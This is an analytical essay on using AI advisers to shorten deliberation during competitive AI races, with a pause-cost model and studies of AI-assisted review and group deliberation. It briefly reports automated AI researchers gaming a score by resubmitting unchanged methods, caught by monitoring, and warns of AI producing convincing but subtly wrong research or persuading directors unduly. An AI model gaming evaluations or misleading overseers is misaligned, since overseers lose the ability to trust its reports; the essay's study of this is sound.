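# Using AI advisers to deliberate faster, so that pausing costs less

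## The problem of pausing and the proposal to think faster

An AI adviser is an AI system that someone uses before a decision to inform them, question them or reason on their behalf. Some writers on AI strategy hope that such advisers will let the people who control very powerful AI think through large and irreversible decisions in days rather than the months they would need alone. This hope comes from a worry about pausing, which in this debate means holding back for a time from competing, or from one particular step, in order to deliberate. Deliberation covers all the thinking and talking, alone or in a group, about what to want and what to do. Reflection is the part of deliberation in which people examine their own values and may change them. Deliberation takes time, and anyone who pauses for it may lose competitive ground, meaning capability, wealth or influence relative to rivals who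 kept going.

### Principals and obedient AI

An AI system's principal is the person or body whose instructions it follows, such as a single user, a company board or a government. The AI company Anthropic uses the word in nearly this sense in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how its Claude models should behave. Claude's principals there are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on the model and the users of those products. Someone on the other side of a negotiation is not a principal, so Claude does not represent them, but it should still treat them honestly and considerately.

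An AI is intent-corrigible if it tries to do what its principal wants and lets the principal correct it or shut it down. Shutdown is only a small part of this. In *Corrigibility* (2017), the AI researcher Paul Christiano wanted AI that would help him find out whether he had built the right AI, fix his mistakes, keep him informed, and get him resources that he would really control. He also wanted it to help him "make better decisions and clarify my preferences", which is what an adviser does. Christiano likes this design because an AI that only roughly knows what its overseer wants can still work out that the overseer would want it to understand better, so small errors should shrink over time. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with the researcher Max Harms, Harms goes further and would make corrigibility the AI's only goal, since any other goal, even curing cancer, gives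 the AI some reason to resist correction.

The drawback of the design is that the principal still makes the hard choices and can get them wrong. Anthropic gives the example of a user who wants a software bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude may voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. A capable AI that followed the same rule for a government would carry out a mistaken policy effectively. Claude is a partial exception, because Anthropic also wants it to refuse some requests as a conscientious objector, including some from Anthropic. But a refusal only rules out one course of action, and the principal still has to find a better one.

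### Wei Dai's objection

Commenting on Christiano's (2019) post *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Wei Dai, a regular participant in online discussions of AI alignment, argued in 2019 that people who use this arrangement lose races. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with what people want) could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence is resources or power whose use the owner can decide later. If the assumption holds, people with obedient AI can keep up with any competitor.

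Dai replied that a human user makes all kinds of mistakes compared with an ideal strategist who pursues the same true goals. An AI that respects those mistakes because it is corrigible will do "much worse", he wrote, than an AI that correctly understands the user's goals and pursues them with superhuman skill. Unaligned AIs that exploit human errors widen the gap. One source of error is that some strategies are too complex or subtle for a human to understand and therefore copy.

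Christiano answered that the instructions can be general, such as "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of the company", or better still an order to acquire flexible influence, and the AI would work out how. Dai found this hard to square with Christiano's earlier writing, where the AI learned much more modest wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected that Christiano used "short-term preferences" narrowly when arguing for safety and broadly when arguing for competitiveness. Christiano then explained that he meant preferences on reflection. Users often cannot tell whether they are in control of a situation, so the wish to stay in control has to mean what they would count as control after thinking it through. Issa Rice, another participant, objected that people who reflect come to disagree with their earlier selves, so an AI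 that acts on their considered wishes will probably upset the person actually giving the orders.

Christiano's answer seems to meet about half of the objection. A principal who gives an order to gather flexible influence avoids many errors of method, but still has to decide what the influence is for. The order also doesn't help with steps that the principal cannot put off. Christiano himself worried that a passing misjudgement might lead people to hand over what they own to an unaligned AI when they could have stayed out of the competition. Dai offers an argument but no measurement, and nobody in the exchange quantifies "much worse".

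Users could make fewer mistakes by thinking harder before they give an AI instructions, but that takes time. An AI that overrides its user's mistakes avoids this delay.

### Why the need to think and the pressure to hurry grow together

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives reasons to expect that hard questions will arrive in busy periods rather than quiet ones, when a principal could accept the delay of a pause. AI that can stand in for human researchers would speed up technological progress in general, and new technology brings decisions that are consequential, hard to reverse and close together. The paper's examples include who may claim resources in space, what rights digital minds should have, and whether to sign treaties that machines would enforce indefinitely, even if both parties came to regret them. These questions are about values as much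 as facts, and there is little precedent for answering them.

The same technology raises the reward for going first. A country that grabs off-world resources early could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. When a technology speeds growth but is dangerous, the country most willing to cut corners on safety grows fastest, and more careful countries may lower their standards to keep up. Faster progress therefore increases both the need for reflection and the disadvantage of pausing for it. That disadvantage is greater for some values than for others. A comment on Christiano's post, *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, observes that certain values need living humans to work out later what to spend resources on. A rival whose goals are already fixed does not depend on this.

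MacAskill and Moorhouse call the underlying pattern asymmetric acceleration. They ask the reader to imagine the scientific, technical and political changes of 1925 to 2025 packed into the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days. President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum, and the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo.

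If everything sped up equally, including people's thoughts, history would run the same course, only faster, so the danger comes from the parts that stay slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology changes at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of a long waking day. People would have less time to understand each development and more pressure to act on it.

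They support the point with a remark by Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over Cuba. He wrote that if the Americans had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, their course "would have been quite different and filled with far more risks". This is one participant's judgement about something that never happened, so it illustrates the danger more than it proves it, but Kennedy knew which options the group had considered in its first day.

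The factor of ten is a forecast. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the efficiency of running AI models improves about tenfold a year and the stock of chips grows about two and a half times, so the research effort AI can supply grows about twenty-five-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5%. Once AI effort is similar in size to human effort, total effort would rise sharply, and they conclude that a century's worth of technological progress is likely to happen in under ten years. They expect progress to be uneven, with mathematics and computer science well ahead of drug development, where experiments take time. A smaller acceleration would create a milder version of the same problem. At a threefold acceleration, the missile crisis would last a little over four days and people would be awake for five and a half hours.

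MacAskill and Moorhouse think that superintelligent AI advisers might help significantly to close the gap. But they still expect good decisions to wait on "the speed of human brains and pace of institutional schedules", and they think the usual way institutions learn, by trial and error over human lifetimes, will be too slow. Some of the delays they list have little to do with thinking. Treaties take years to negotiate, and terms of office last for years. In 2025, British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best publicly available AI models. Officials also choose human advisers largely by acquaintance, loyalty and ideology, and may well choose AI advisers the same way. MacAskill and Moorhouse's view of these bottlenecks is a judgement, and they do not estimate how much of the time a given decision takes is due to them.

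### The proposal as an argument

Others give AI advisers a larger role. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber imagines a worldwide conversation that ends in broad agreement to halt the race towards self-improving superintelligence, but he doubts that people could reason together quickly enough and at a large enough scale without AI advisers. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* adds that AI systems with sound judgement might recognise runaway AI progress as dangerous and advise against it.

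For a principal under competitive pressure, the proposal comes to this:

1. AI advisers can compress deliberation, so that thinking which would take people months takes days or weeks.
2. The compressed deliberation reaches conclusions as good as the slow kind would have reached.
3. The conclusions still belong to the principal.
4. Rivals do not gain as much speed from AI as the principal's deliberation does.

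Therefore a principal can pause, reflect properly and lose little competitive ground.

This is a rather neat reply to Dai. The AI that acts in the world stays obedient, and the advisers catch the principal's mistakes before they become instructions. But the argument depends on all four premises. If the thinking can't be sped up, the pause stays long. If the fast answer is worse than the slow one, the principal makes the same error sooner. If the answer is excellent but not the principal's own, the AI has in effect made the decision, which intent-corrigibility was meant to prevent. And if rivals advance ten times faster while the principal thinks ten times faster, the principal loses as much ground during the short pause as it used to lose during the long one.

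Each premise can also be partly true. MacAskill and Moorhouse in effect grant some compression and deny that it goes all the way, and what a partial speed-up is worth depends on a calculation of what the pause costs. The premises also pull against each other. The easiest way to speed up a deliberation is to take people out of it, and every person removed makes the third premise harder to defend. (Christiano has suggested separating deliberation from competition, so that AI competes on people's behalf while they think at their own pace; that would make speed matter much less.)

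### Three ways for a board to use AI

How strongly the premises support using AI advisers depends on what the AI does. Suppose a company has finished training a powerful AI system and its board must decide whether to release it. A competitor is a few months behind. Without AI help, the directors would want ten weeks to read the test results, question the engineers, hear outside experts, argue and vote. Much of that work concerns facts, such as how often the system helps an attacker break into a network. Some of it is reflection. The directors must consider how much risk they may impose on people who have no say in the decision, and whether they care about being first for its own sake or only for what it would let them do.

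In *assisted reflection* the directors think and AI helps them. An adviser summarises the test reports, answers questions at any hour, and makes the best case against a director's current view. It can also help directors examine their values. DemNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, describes tools in *Deliberative Muscles & AI* that, before a discussion, prompt participants to state their values and bring out tensions in their reasoning. The board's ten weeks might shrink considerably, but the directors still have to read, talk and change their minds at human speed. Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, would limit AI to about this role. He would use it only for exploration, finding options and considerations, and leave the normative judgement, and accountability for it, with people.

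In *delegated reflection*, AI systems argue the release question among themselves overnight, at greater length than any board could, and in the morning the directors receive a recommendation with reasons, which they ratify or send back. What ratification means depends on whether the proposal is understandable or merely evaluable, a distinction that Rice drew in the 2019 exchange and credited to Dai. Humans can follow the rationale of an understandable proposal themselves, but for a merely evaluable one they can only run some procedure, with further AI assistants, that scores the rationale for them. A board that insists on understanding the recommendation loses some of the time it saved, but if it settles for a score, it needs grounds to trust the assistants that produced it. *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025) argues that people should believe an AI's conclusion for good reason, and not because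 the AI is superhumanly persuasive.

With *predicted reflection*, an AI uses minutes, past votes and interviews to estimate what the directors would conclude if they deliberated for the ten weeks, or for ten years, so they need not deliberate at all. Rice distinguished this from humans doing the reflecting themselves, and similar early systems exist. DemNext lists chatbots that infer a participant's position from demographic data, and AI agents that stand in for people in simulated deliberations. In *Can LLMs Advance Democratic Values?*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) examine proposals to represent voters by predicting their preferences over choices they have not seen, and ask whether such uses serve democratic values. MacAskill touched on the idea in a 2025 interview, *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"*. He said an adviser might tell him what it thinks he wants to hear, or what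 it thinks he would want to hear if he were sufficiently reflective (which he called "a lot better"), or it might have a moral character of its own and push back.

Prediction is the fastest of these methods and the hardest to check, because the long discussion that would confirm or refute the estimate never takes place. It also raises Rice's worry. Suppose the AI reports that the directors, after ten years of thought, would keep the system off the market, but they now want to release it on Monday. An intent-corrigible AI has to let them overrule the estimate, and the directors would need time to decide whether they should.

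## Working out what a pause costs

Even a board that hands most of its thinking to AI will need some time of its own. During that time, whatever good the principal would have done is delayed, and the principal falls behind any rivals who keep going. For a principal with no rivals, the only loss is from the delay.

### The cost of delay as such

In a discussion of whether people could finish deliberating before anyone settles space, Christiano estimated that each year of delay loses about a billionth of the future's value. At that rate, a thousand years of deliberation would lose about a millionth. His main reason is that travel between stars is slow. If the journeys take millennia, leaving a year or two later makes little difference to what people eventually achieve. He gave the number in passing and did not derive it. He also expects strong global coordination before space settlement begins,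 so his estimate applies to a world in which nobody is racing.

A comment on *To reduce astronomical waste*, a forum post about when to launch space probes, describes how neighbours affect the choice to wait. Someone alone in the universe could stay at home and develop faster probes first, but if they had neighbours, the neighbours might take the nearby space while they waited.

Christiano's figure also depends on counting the whole long-run future. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day. If superintelligence would have prevented those deaths, a year's delay means about 62 million more deaths. Bostrom still favours a pause in many of his models, usually of months or a few years, because waiting makes the launch safer. But his count applies when the whole world waits. If one company stops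 and its rivals carry on, superintelligence arrives at roughly the same time, and the company mainly loses its position relative to them.

### A simple model of falling behind

The model below is an original illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Suppose a government would need H months to reach a decision without AI. AI can speed up some of the work, and the fraction that it can speed up is the compressible share, f. The speed-up factor, s, is how many times faster that share runs with AI. Everything else takes as long as before, so the deliberation lasts T months:

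T = H × [(1 − f) + f/s]

If the government stops completely while its rivals double their capability every d months, the rivals gain a factor of 2^(T/d) on it.

Suppose a decision needs twelve months unaided, with f = 0.8, s = 50 and d = 4. Without AI, the rivals double three times, growing by a factor of 8. With AI, the compressible work shrinks from 9.6 months to about six days, and the other 2.4 months don't change. T is then about 2.6 months, and the rivals grow by a factor of about 1.6.

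That is a large saving, but faster AI would add little to it, because nearly all of the remaining pause is human time. Even infinitely fast AI would leave T at 2.4 months and the rivals' gain at a factor of about 1.5.

Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. It originally described how far extra processors can speed up a computation, and the formula for T is the same law with months of deliberation in place of computing time. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, explains the limit through the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Adding up a long list of numbers has a short critical path, because many processors can add pairs at once and then add the sums. Calculating the paths of three bodies that attract one another has a long one, because each position depends on the last. The critical path of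 a deliberation includes steps done by people, and Sandberg notes that the slowest participant in an interaction sets its overall speed. Waiting for information also causes delay. If a government needs the result of a trial, thinking faster will not make the trial finish sooner.

For the same twelve-month deliberation and four-month doubling, the length of the pause and the rivals' gain are:

| Compressible share | AI 5 times faster | AI 50 times faster | AI infinitely fast |
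|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.5 | 7.2 months, 3.5× | 6.1 months, 2.9× | 6.0 months, 2.8× |
| f = 0.8 | 4.3 months, 2.1× | 2.6 months, 1.6× | 2.4 months, 1.5× |
| f = 0.95 | 2.9 months, 1.6× | 0.8 months, 1.2× | 0.6 months, 1.1× |

The share of the work that AI can speed up, f, soon matters more than the speedup, s. Once s passes f/(1 − f), which is 4 when f is 0.8, the human part takes up more than half of the pause. If f is 0.8 and s is 50, making the AI infinitely fast saves six days, while raising f to 0.85 saves eighteen. An adviser that is only five times faster but can help with 95% of the work finishes almost as soon as one that is fifty times faster but can help with only 80%. The figure of 0.8 needs checking, since it depends on which parts of a deliberation people have to do themselves. The model also leaves out rivals who use AI to speed themselves up, and principals who have to pause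 more than once.

### Whether the lead is long enough

Whether a principal can accept a 1.6-fold gain by its rivals depends on how far ahead it started. Its lead, L, is the time a rival, at its current pace, needs to reach the principal's present position. A pause is acceptable when T is no longer than L, because the principal then resumes level with its rivals or ahead of them. This lead test doesn't require an estimate of the rivals' doubling time, because T and L are both lengths of time.

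Bostrom describes a pause of this kind, in which the frontrunner uses some or all of its lead to take extra precautions. He finds it relatively attractive because it requires no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks it is unclear who is ahead in AI now, and that any lead is "a small number of months".

Suppose the lead is three months. The government that deliberates unaided for a year fails the test badly and returns to find its rival almost five times as capable. With AI advisers, its pause takes 2.6 months and passes with under two weeks to spare. If the lead is two months, the pause fails, and faster advisers can't rescue it because T never drops below 2.4 months. To pass, the compressible share would have to rise to about 0.85, or to about 0.94 for a lead of one month. A principal that is level with its rivals has no lead, so its pause fails however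 fast it deliberates.

Some decisions can be made in time without AI advisers. The board that wanted ten weeks to decide on a release could take all ten if its competitor were three months behind. Advisers that cut this to about two weeks would still be useful, because the company would keep most of its lead for the next decision.

### What a lost lead costs

The lead test is too strict for contests in which loss is gradual. A firm that slips from first to a close second loses some customers and can win them back, so how much its rivals gain is a better guide than whether it still leads. In other contests, the first to reach some threshold takes nearly everything. The leader may then lose nothing if its pause is a day shorter than its lead, but it loses the whole prize if the pause is a day longer than its lead. The rush for resources in space that MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about could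 be a contest of this kind.

Financial trading is a close existing example of how much a delay can cost. Sandberg reports claims that a one-millisecond advantage is worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and points out that when the fastest takes all, traders have reason to spend more on speed than they otherwise would. He also cites a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which teams racing to build transformative AI tend to end up with unsafe AI, and the danger grows when they can see each other's progress.

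Threshold contests also make it harmful to misjudge the lead, which depends partly on rivals' unreleased work. Suppose the principal knows only that its lead is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and six months. A twelve-month pause is certain to lose the lead. A pause of 2.6 months loses it 43% of the time, and one of 0.8 months, which needs f = 0.95, loses it 14% of the time. Compression lowers the risk without removing it, so a principal who cannot measure its lead has a reason to want T well below its best guess of that lead.

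Falling behind can also do harm before anyone is overtaken, and the lead test does not count this harm. Christiano imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who would like to promise each other respectful treatment while neither knows who will end up more powerful. They talk slowly, as suits them, while the competition between them accelerates. Before they can agree, it is clear which of them has won, and they have permanently lost the chance to bargain without knowing the winner.

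### Pausing only in part

So far the principal has stopped completely, but many pauses can be narrower. A company might hold back a release while continuing its research. If a principal keeps a fraction p of its usual pace, its rivals gain only a factor of 2^((1 − p)T/d), and the pause uses up (1 − p)T months of lead. A government that kept 80% of its pace through the full unaided year would use up 2.4 months, the same as if it stopped completely with infinitely fast advisers. Narrowing a pause can thus preserve as much of the lead as shortening it with AI advisers, without requiring any AI.

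Bostrom similarly advises moving quickly to a very capable system and then slowing down before full deployment. Researchers can learn most at that stage because they have the actual system to test.

Not every decision allows this. A laboratory cannot keep building a more capable system while it decides whether to build it. Holding back a product also costs revenue, some of which might have paid for the research that was supposed to continue.

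### How fast rivals advance

The four-month doubling in the example comes from measurements of AI models, not of rivals' wealth or influence. The main source is *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that sets AI models tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Since 2023, the horizon of the leading models has doubled about every 131 days, a little over four months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, reports that METR corrected an error in March 2026 and that its newer fit gives about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158.

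The estimated doubling time depends on the starting date. METR found a doubling time of 89 days when it counted only from 2024, and 196 days when it counted from 2019. In the worked example, the faster trend would let rivals advance by a factor of about 17 during an unaided year and 1.8 during the 2.6-month pause. On the slower trend, the factors would be 3.6 and 1.3.

Any of these rates could also change. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. But *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a researcher at METR, reports that the researcher's forecasts of AI software skills looked much too conservative after only a month.

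Task length is a poor measure of competitive position. METR drew its tasks from software engineering and research, so they provide little evidence about winning customers, negotiating or running a factory. The January version had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its set, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and those for two older versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

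A larger problem is that nobody has shown how task length converts into power. A company whose models handle tasks twice as long might have far more revenue or influence over governments if the longer tasks include the research that produces the next model, or hardly any more if everyone can buy the same models. So 2^(T/d) shows how quickly a gap in capability could open, but a principal still has to judge how much the gap would matter. The lead test avoids part of this difficulty, but it requires someone to decide what counts as catching up.

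### When the quality of the answer depends on the time

The model treats a deliberation as a job of fixed length H, which the principal either finishes or doesn't. An exchange between Issa Rice and Wei Dai suggests a better approach, which is to treat the quality of a deliberation as a function of the time available for it. Rice had compared several methods for finding out what people really want and listed speed among the properties that distinguish them. If many AIs are competing, Rice wrote, a deliberation has to produce an answer quickly, or a series of answers as it goes along, so that the AIs know which resources are worth acquiring. If the first successful project gains a decisive advantage, it can take its time. Dai responded by proposing the function of time, and added that the time available may itself change, for instance after a project has won such an advantage. Rice tentatively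 agreed.

On this view, a principal with a short lead can ask how good an answer it can reach before the lead runs out. With f = 0.8 and s = 50, it can deliberate as much in one month of pause as it could in about 4.6 months unaided. A government with a one-month lead fails the lead test for its twelve-month deliberation, but it could still complete the equivalent of about 4.6 of those months. Whether its answer would be nearly as good as one reached after all twelve depends on how answer quality grows with deliberation time.

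If most of the benefit of a pause comes early, a short pause captures most of it. Bostrom assumes that safety work on a finished system progresses very rapidly in the first weeks or months, fast for about another year, and much more slowly after that. But questions of value may not become clear on the same schedule.

*With the future of the world in your hands*, an amateur mathematical essay, assumes much slower learning. The chance of making the right choice starts at 50% and climbs towards 95%, covering half of that distance in ten years. Waiting means missing the growth the prize would have had if the thinker had already won it. The best time to stop thinking is then (1/k) × ln(1 + k/r), where k is the rate of learning and r is the rate of growth. The size of the prize doesn't affect the result, because a bigger prize raises the value of a better decision and the loss from waiting in equal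 measure. The formula gives three years of thought at 30% annual growth and one year at 100%.

If rivals double every four months, their growth rate r is about 2.1 a year, and the formula recommends a pause of 5.7 months. Advisers who make learning 4.6 times faster shorten the pause only to 5.4 months, but they raise the chance of a right choice from 51% to 56%. With a fixed H, the same advisers cut the pause by more than three-quarters. The results differ because faster learning makes each extra month of thought more valuable, so the principal uses nearly all of the speed-up to get a better answer. AI advisers might therefore improve pauses a good deal without making them much shorter.

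The exact percentages deserve little weight because they depend on an invented learning rate and on the assumption that a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains. More time may not help, either. According to another comment on Rice's post, a person deliberating alone is very likely to get stuck or go badly wrong, and groups often do too.

Rice's idea of a series of answers suits a principal who has little time now and may have more later. The principal could first settle only what cannot wait, such as which resources to acquire, and decide what to use them for once its position is secure.

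## Dividing the deliberation between people and machines

Whether a company board could reach an f of 0.8 depends on what its directors do in the ten weeks before they decide on a release. They gather facts about the system, list their options, look for arguments, forecast each option's results, and draft a decision. They also have to understand the material, change their minds where it gives them reason to, settle their disagreements, and consult people who have a right to be heard. AI can do much of the research, arguing and drafting without them. The other steps happen in people's heads or between people, so they run at roughly human speed even when AI makes them easier.

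### Research, forecasts and drafts

Much of the board's fact-gathering is technical, such as finding out whether retraining would make the system less useful to attackers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well AI does this sort of work. They built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to reduce ten faults in small language models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

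For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On all seven faults for which people submitted ideas, the best AI method beat the best human one, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

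The agents could work unsupervised because people had already built benchmarks that separated good methods from bad ones. Monitoring still caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Many of the board's questions, such as how much risk the company may impose on strangers, have no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that where people cannot easily check research, AI can produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. A board can therefore delegate measurements more safely than judgements about what they imply. Some measurements, such as a two-week trial with outside testers, also take a fixed amount of time.

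AI can list options and arguments in minutes. Directors can then work through the lists themselves, as in assisted reflection, or have AI systems debate them, as in delegated reflection. A board can seriously weigh perhaps five options, so a list of fifty gives the directors more to read, but if the AI picks the five, it shapes the decision before they start weighing them.

Trust is a bigger problem for AI forecasting than speed. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose AI tools that forecast new technologies and their strategic implications, and add that a sufficiently trusted system with a strong record could bring different parties' expectations closer together. But a tool's record can be judged only as its predictions come due, so a board that wants to rely on one has to start testing it well before the pause. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt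 also recommend preparing early, for instance by collecting examples of past errors to help develop AI that steers people away from big mistakes. Forecasts are useful in both assisted and delegated reflection, and predicted reflection is itself a forecast about the directors.

Drafting is the easiest step to hand over in any of the three forms. An AI can write a resolution, a dissent and a set of release conditions within a minute, and people then read and amend them.

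### Understanding, agreement and consultation

Directors who need to understand a test report can ask an AI to explain it at any hour. Software developers already use AI in a similar way when they review one another's code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand proposed changes or guide their review. But 89% also checked whether AI comments on the changes were valid, so part of any time saved goes into verification. Delegated reflection cuts the reading further, since the directors need to understand only the recommendation and the reasons for it. They then depend on the AI to include the important facts in those reasons.

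A change of mind is harder to speed up. An AI can give a director the strongest objection to her view on the first day rather than, say, the sixth week, but she may still want to sleep on it and talk to someone she trusts. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's list of useful tools includes "AI for philosophy", which might assist people's reflection on moral questions or tackle hard philosophical questions directly. If the AI tackles the questions itself, the board is delegating and needs evidence that the AI is good at philosophy. Speed can also be misleading here, since a director may change her mind quickly only because the AI is persuasive.

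AI may be more useful for settling disagreements. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt observe that negotiators often miss agreements that would suit everyone, especially when time is short, there are many parties, or people cannot openly share what they know. An AI could search through many possible agreements, estimate what different coalitions would think of each, and use confidential information without revealing it. If half the board wants to release the system and half wants to hold it back, the AI might find a limited release that both halves can accept. The directors would still have to agree to it, and a compromise may not exist if they disagree about values. Forethought warns that the same tools could help small cliques gain and keep power, or commit people to choices before they are wise enough to make them. Negotiation suits assisted reflection, or delegated reflection if AI agents do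 the bargaining and the directors ratify the result.

Of the steps in deliberation, consultation depends most on other people's time. A board might owe a hearing to its staff, its customers, a regulator and the people whose networks a misused system could attack. AI can translate documents, interview many people at once and summarise thousands of replies, but people still need notice, time to read and a chance to respond. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States remade its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, experts and advocates gave many rounds of feedback, and doctors and patient groups widely praised the result, but the process took 20 years. An AI could predict what patients would say, but even a good prediction would not satisfy their right to speak for themselves. Consultation therefore suits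 only assisted reflection.

### When people become the limit

Software companies have already sped up one part of a longer process and left people to do the rest. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double their output within twelve months. The company measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for others to review. The average developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Other things changed at the company over that period, and the study's main estimate is that AI increased output 1.46-fold.

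The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle and could not keep up. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which people left a written comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

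So the company doubled its output partly by having people look at less of it. This did no obvious damage, since the share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, although He and colleagues note that this measure misses some defects and maintenance problems. A board that receives many AI-written memos every morning could easily start approving them without comment too, and it cannot always undo a release the way a developer undoes a code change.

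The fall in human review may not be widespread. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations, humans reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it.

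Gains at one stage can also shrink before they reach the final product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Those who adopted successive AI tools, up to agents that work on their own, made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes) but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, but total use of new apps did not grow.

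Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the later stages, where people review, combine and launch the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which makes each a poor substitute for the other. At that value, even unlimited AI-written code would raise final output by only a finite amount, as Amdahl's law would also predict. In a rough calculation using that law, if every release needs a fixed amount of coding and coding has become 2.8 times faster, a 30% rise in releases implies that coding was only about 36% of the work. Demirer advises looking for the places where people spend too much time and seeing how AI can help there, MIT Sloan reports. For a board, those places are more likely to be reading and meetings than drafting.

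People also overestimate how much time AI saves them. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), Yu, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,691 participants on simple tasks that take under five minutes, such as arithmetic or naming an Olympic medallist. Participants expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds per task. It saved 7.5 seconds, a saving too small to distinguish from chance, and on the easier tasks it made them ten seconds slower. Writing the prompt took longer than dealing with the answer. People who had just used AI believed more strongly that it was faster. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 1,237 people, in which those with AI took as long as those without it but felt they had put in less effort.

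A minute spent on a prompt hardly matters in a ten-week deliberation, so AI might still save a board time despite these results. But the results suggest that directors' impressions are poor evidence of how much time AI saves, because work that feels easier may also feel faster. A board that wants to know its f should time a practice deliberation.

In office work, as in deliberation, people must take responsibility for material that AI produced faster than they can read it, so the finding that review becomes the limiting step probably carries over. The gains in deliberation will probably not be the same size, because the studies measure how many small items developers finish in a month, whereas a board has one decision to make and cares how soon it is made. A team can double its monthly output without finishing any single item sooner. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written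 changes spent longer in review than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

Developers can also run their code to see whether it works, whereas directors have no comparable test for a value judgement. A code reviewer mainly looks for faults in someone else's work, but a director has to form her own view. The software figures therefore probably overstate how much AI would speed up the board's reflection, although they may understate how much it would speed up the research. Demirer and colleagues caution that software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI and that their estimates may not apply elsewhere.

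### Trials of AI in group deliberation

A few experiments have studied groups of people who deliberate with AI. An early and influential one tested the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), the researchers ran it with 5,734 UK residents in April and May 2023, using a version of Chinchilla, a language model much weaker than today's. They published the results in 2024.

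Members of a small group each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system generated candidate statements of the group's common ground, predicted how each member would rank them, and held a simulated election to choose among them. The members then ranked the leading statements themselves and criticised the winner. The system revised the winning statement in response, and the members voted again.

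Each question took about fifteen minutes. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and that the groups ended less divided than they began. Tessler and colleagues add that the system wrote its statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. This saved time only on drafting, because participants still had to write, read, rank and criticise at their own pace.

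*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's objection that building a system to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. On Volpe's reading, Habermas treated consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion, not as its aim. On a board, a statement that every director can sign might leave out the disagreement they most need to discuss.

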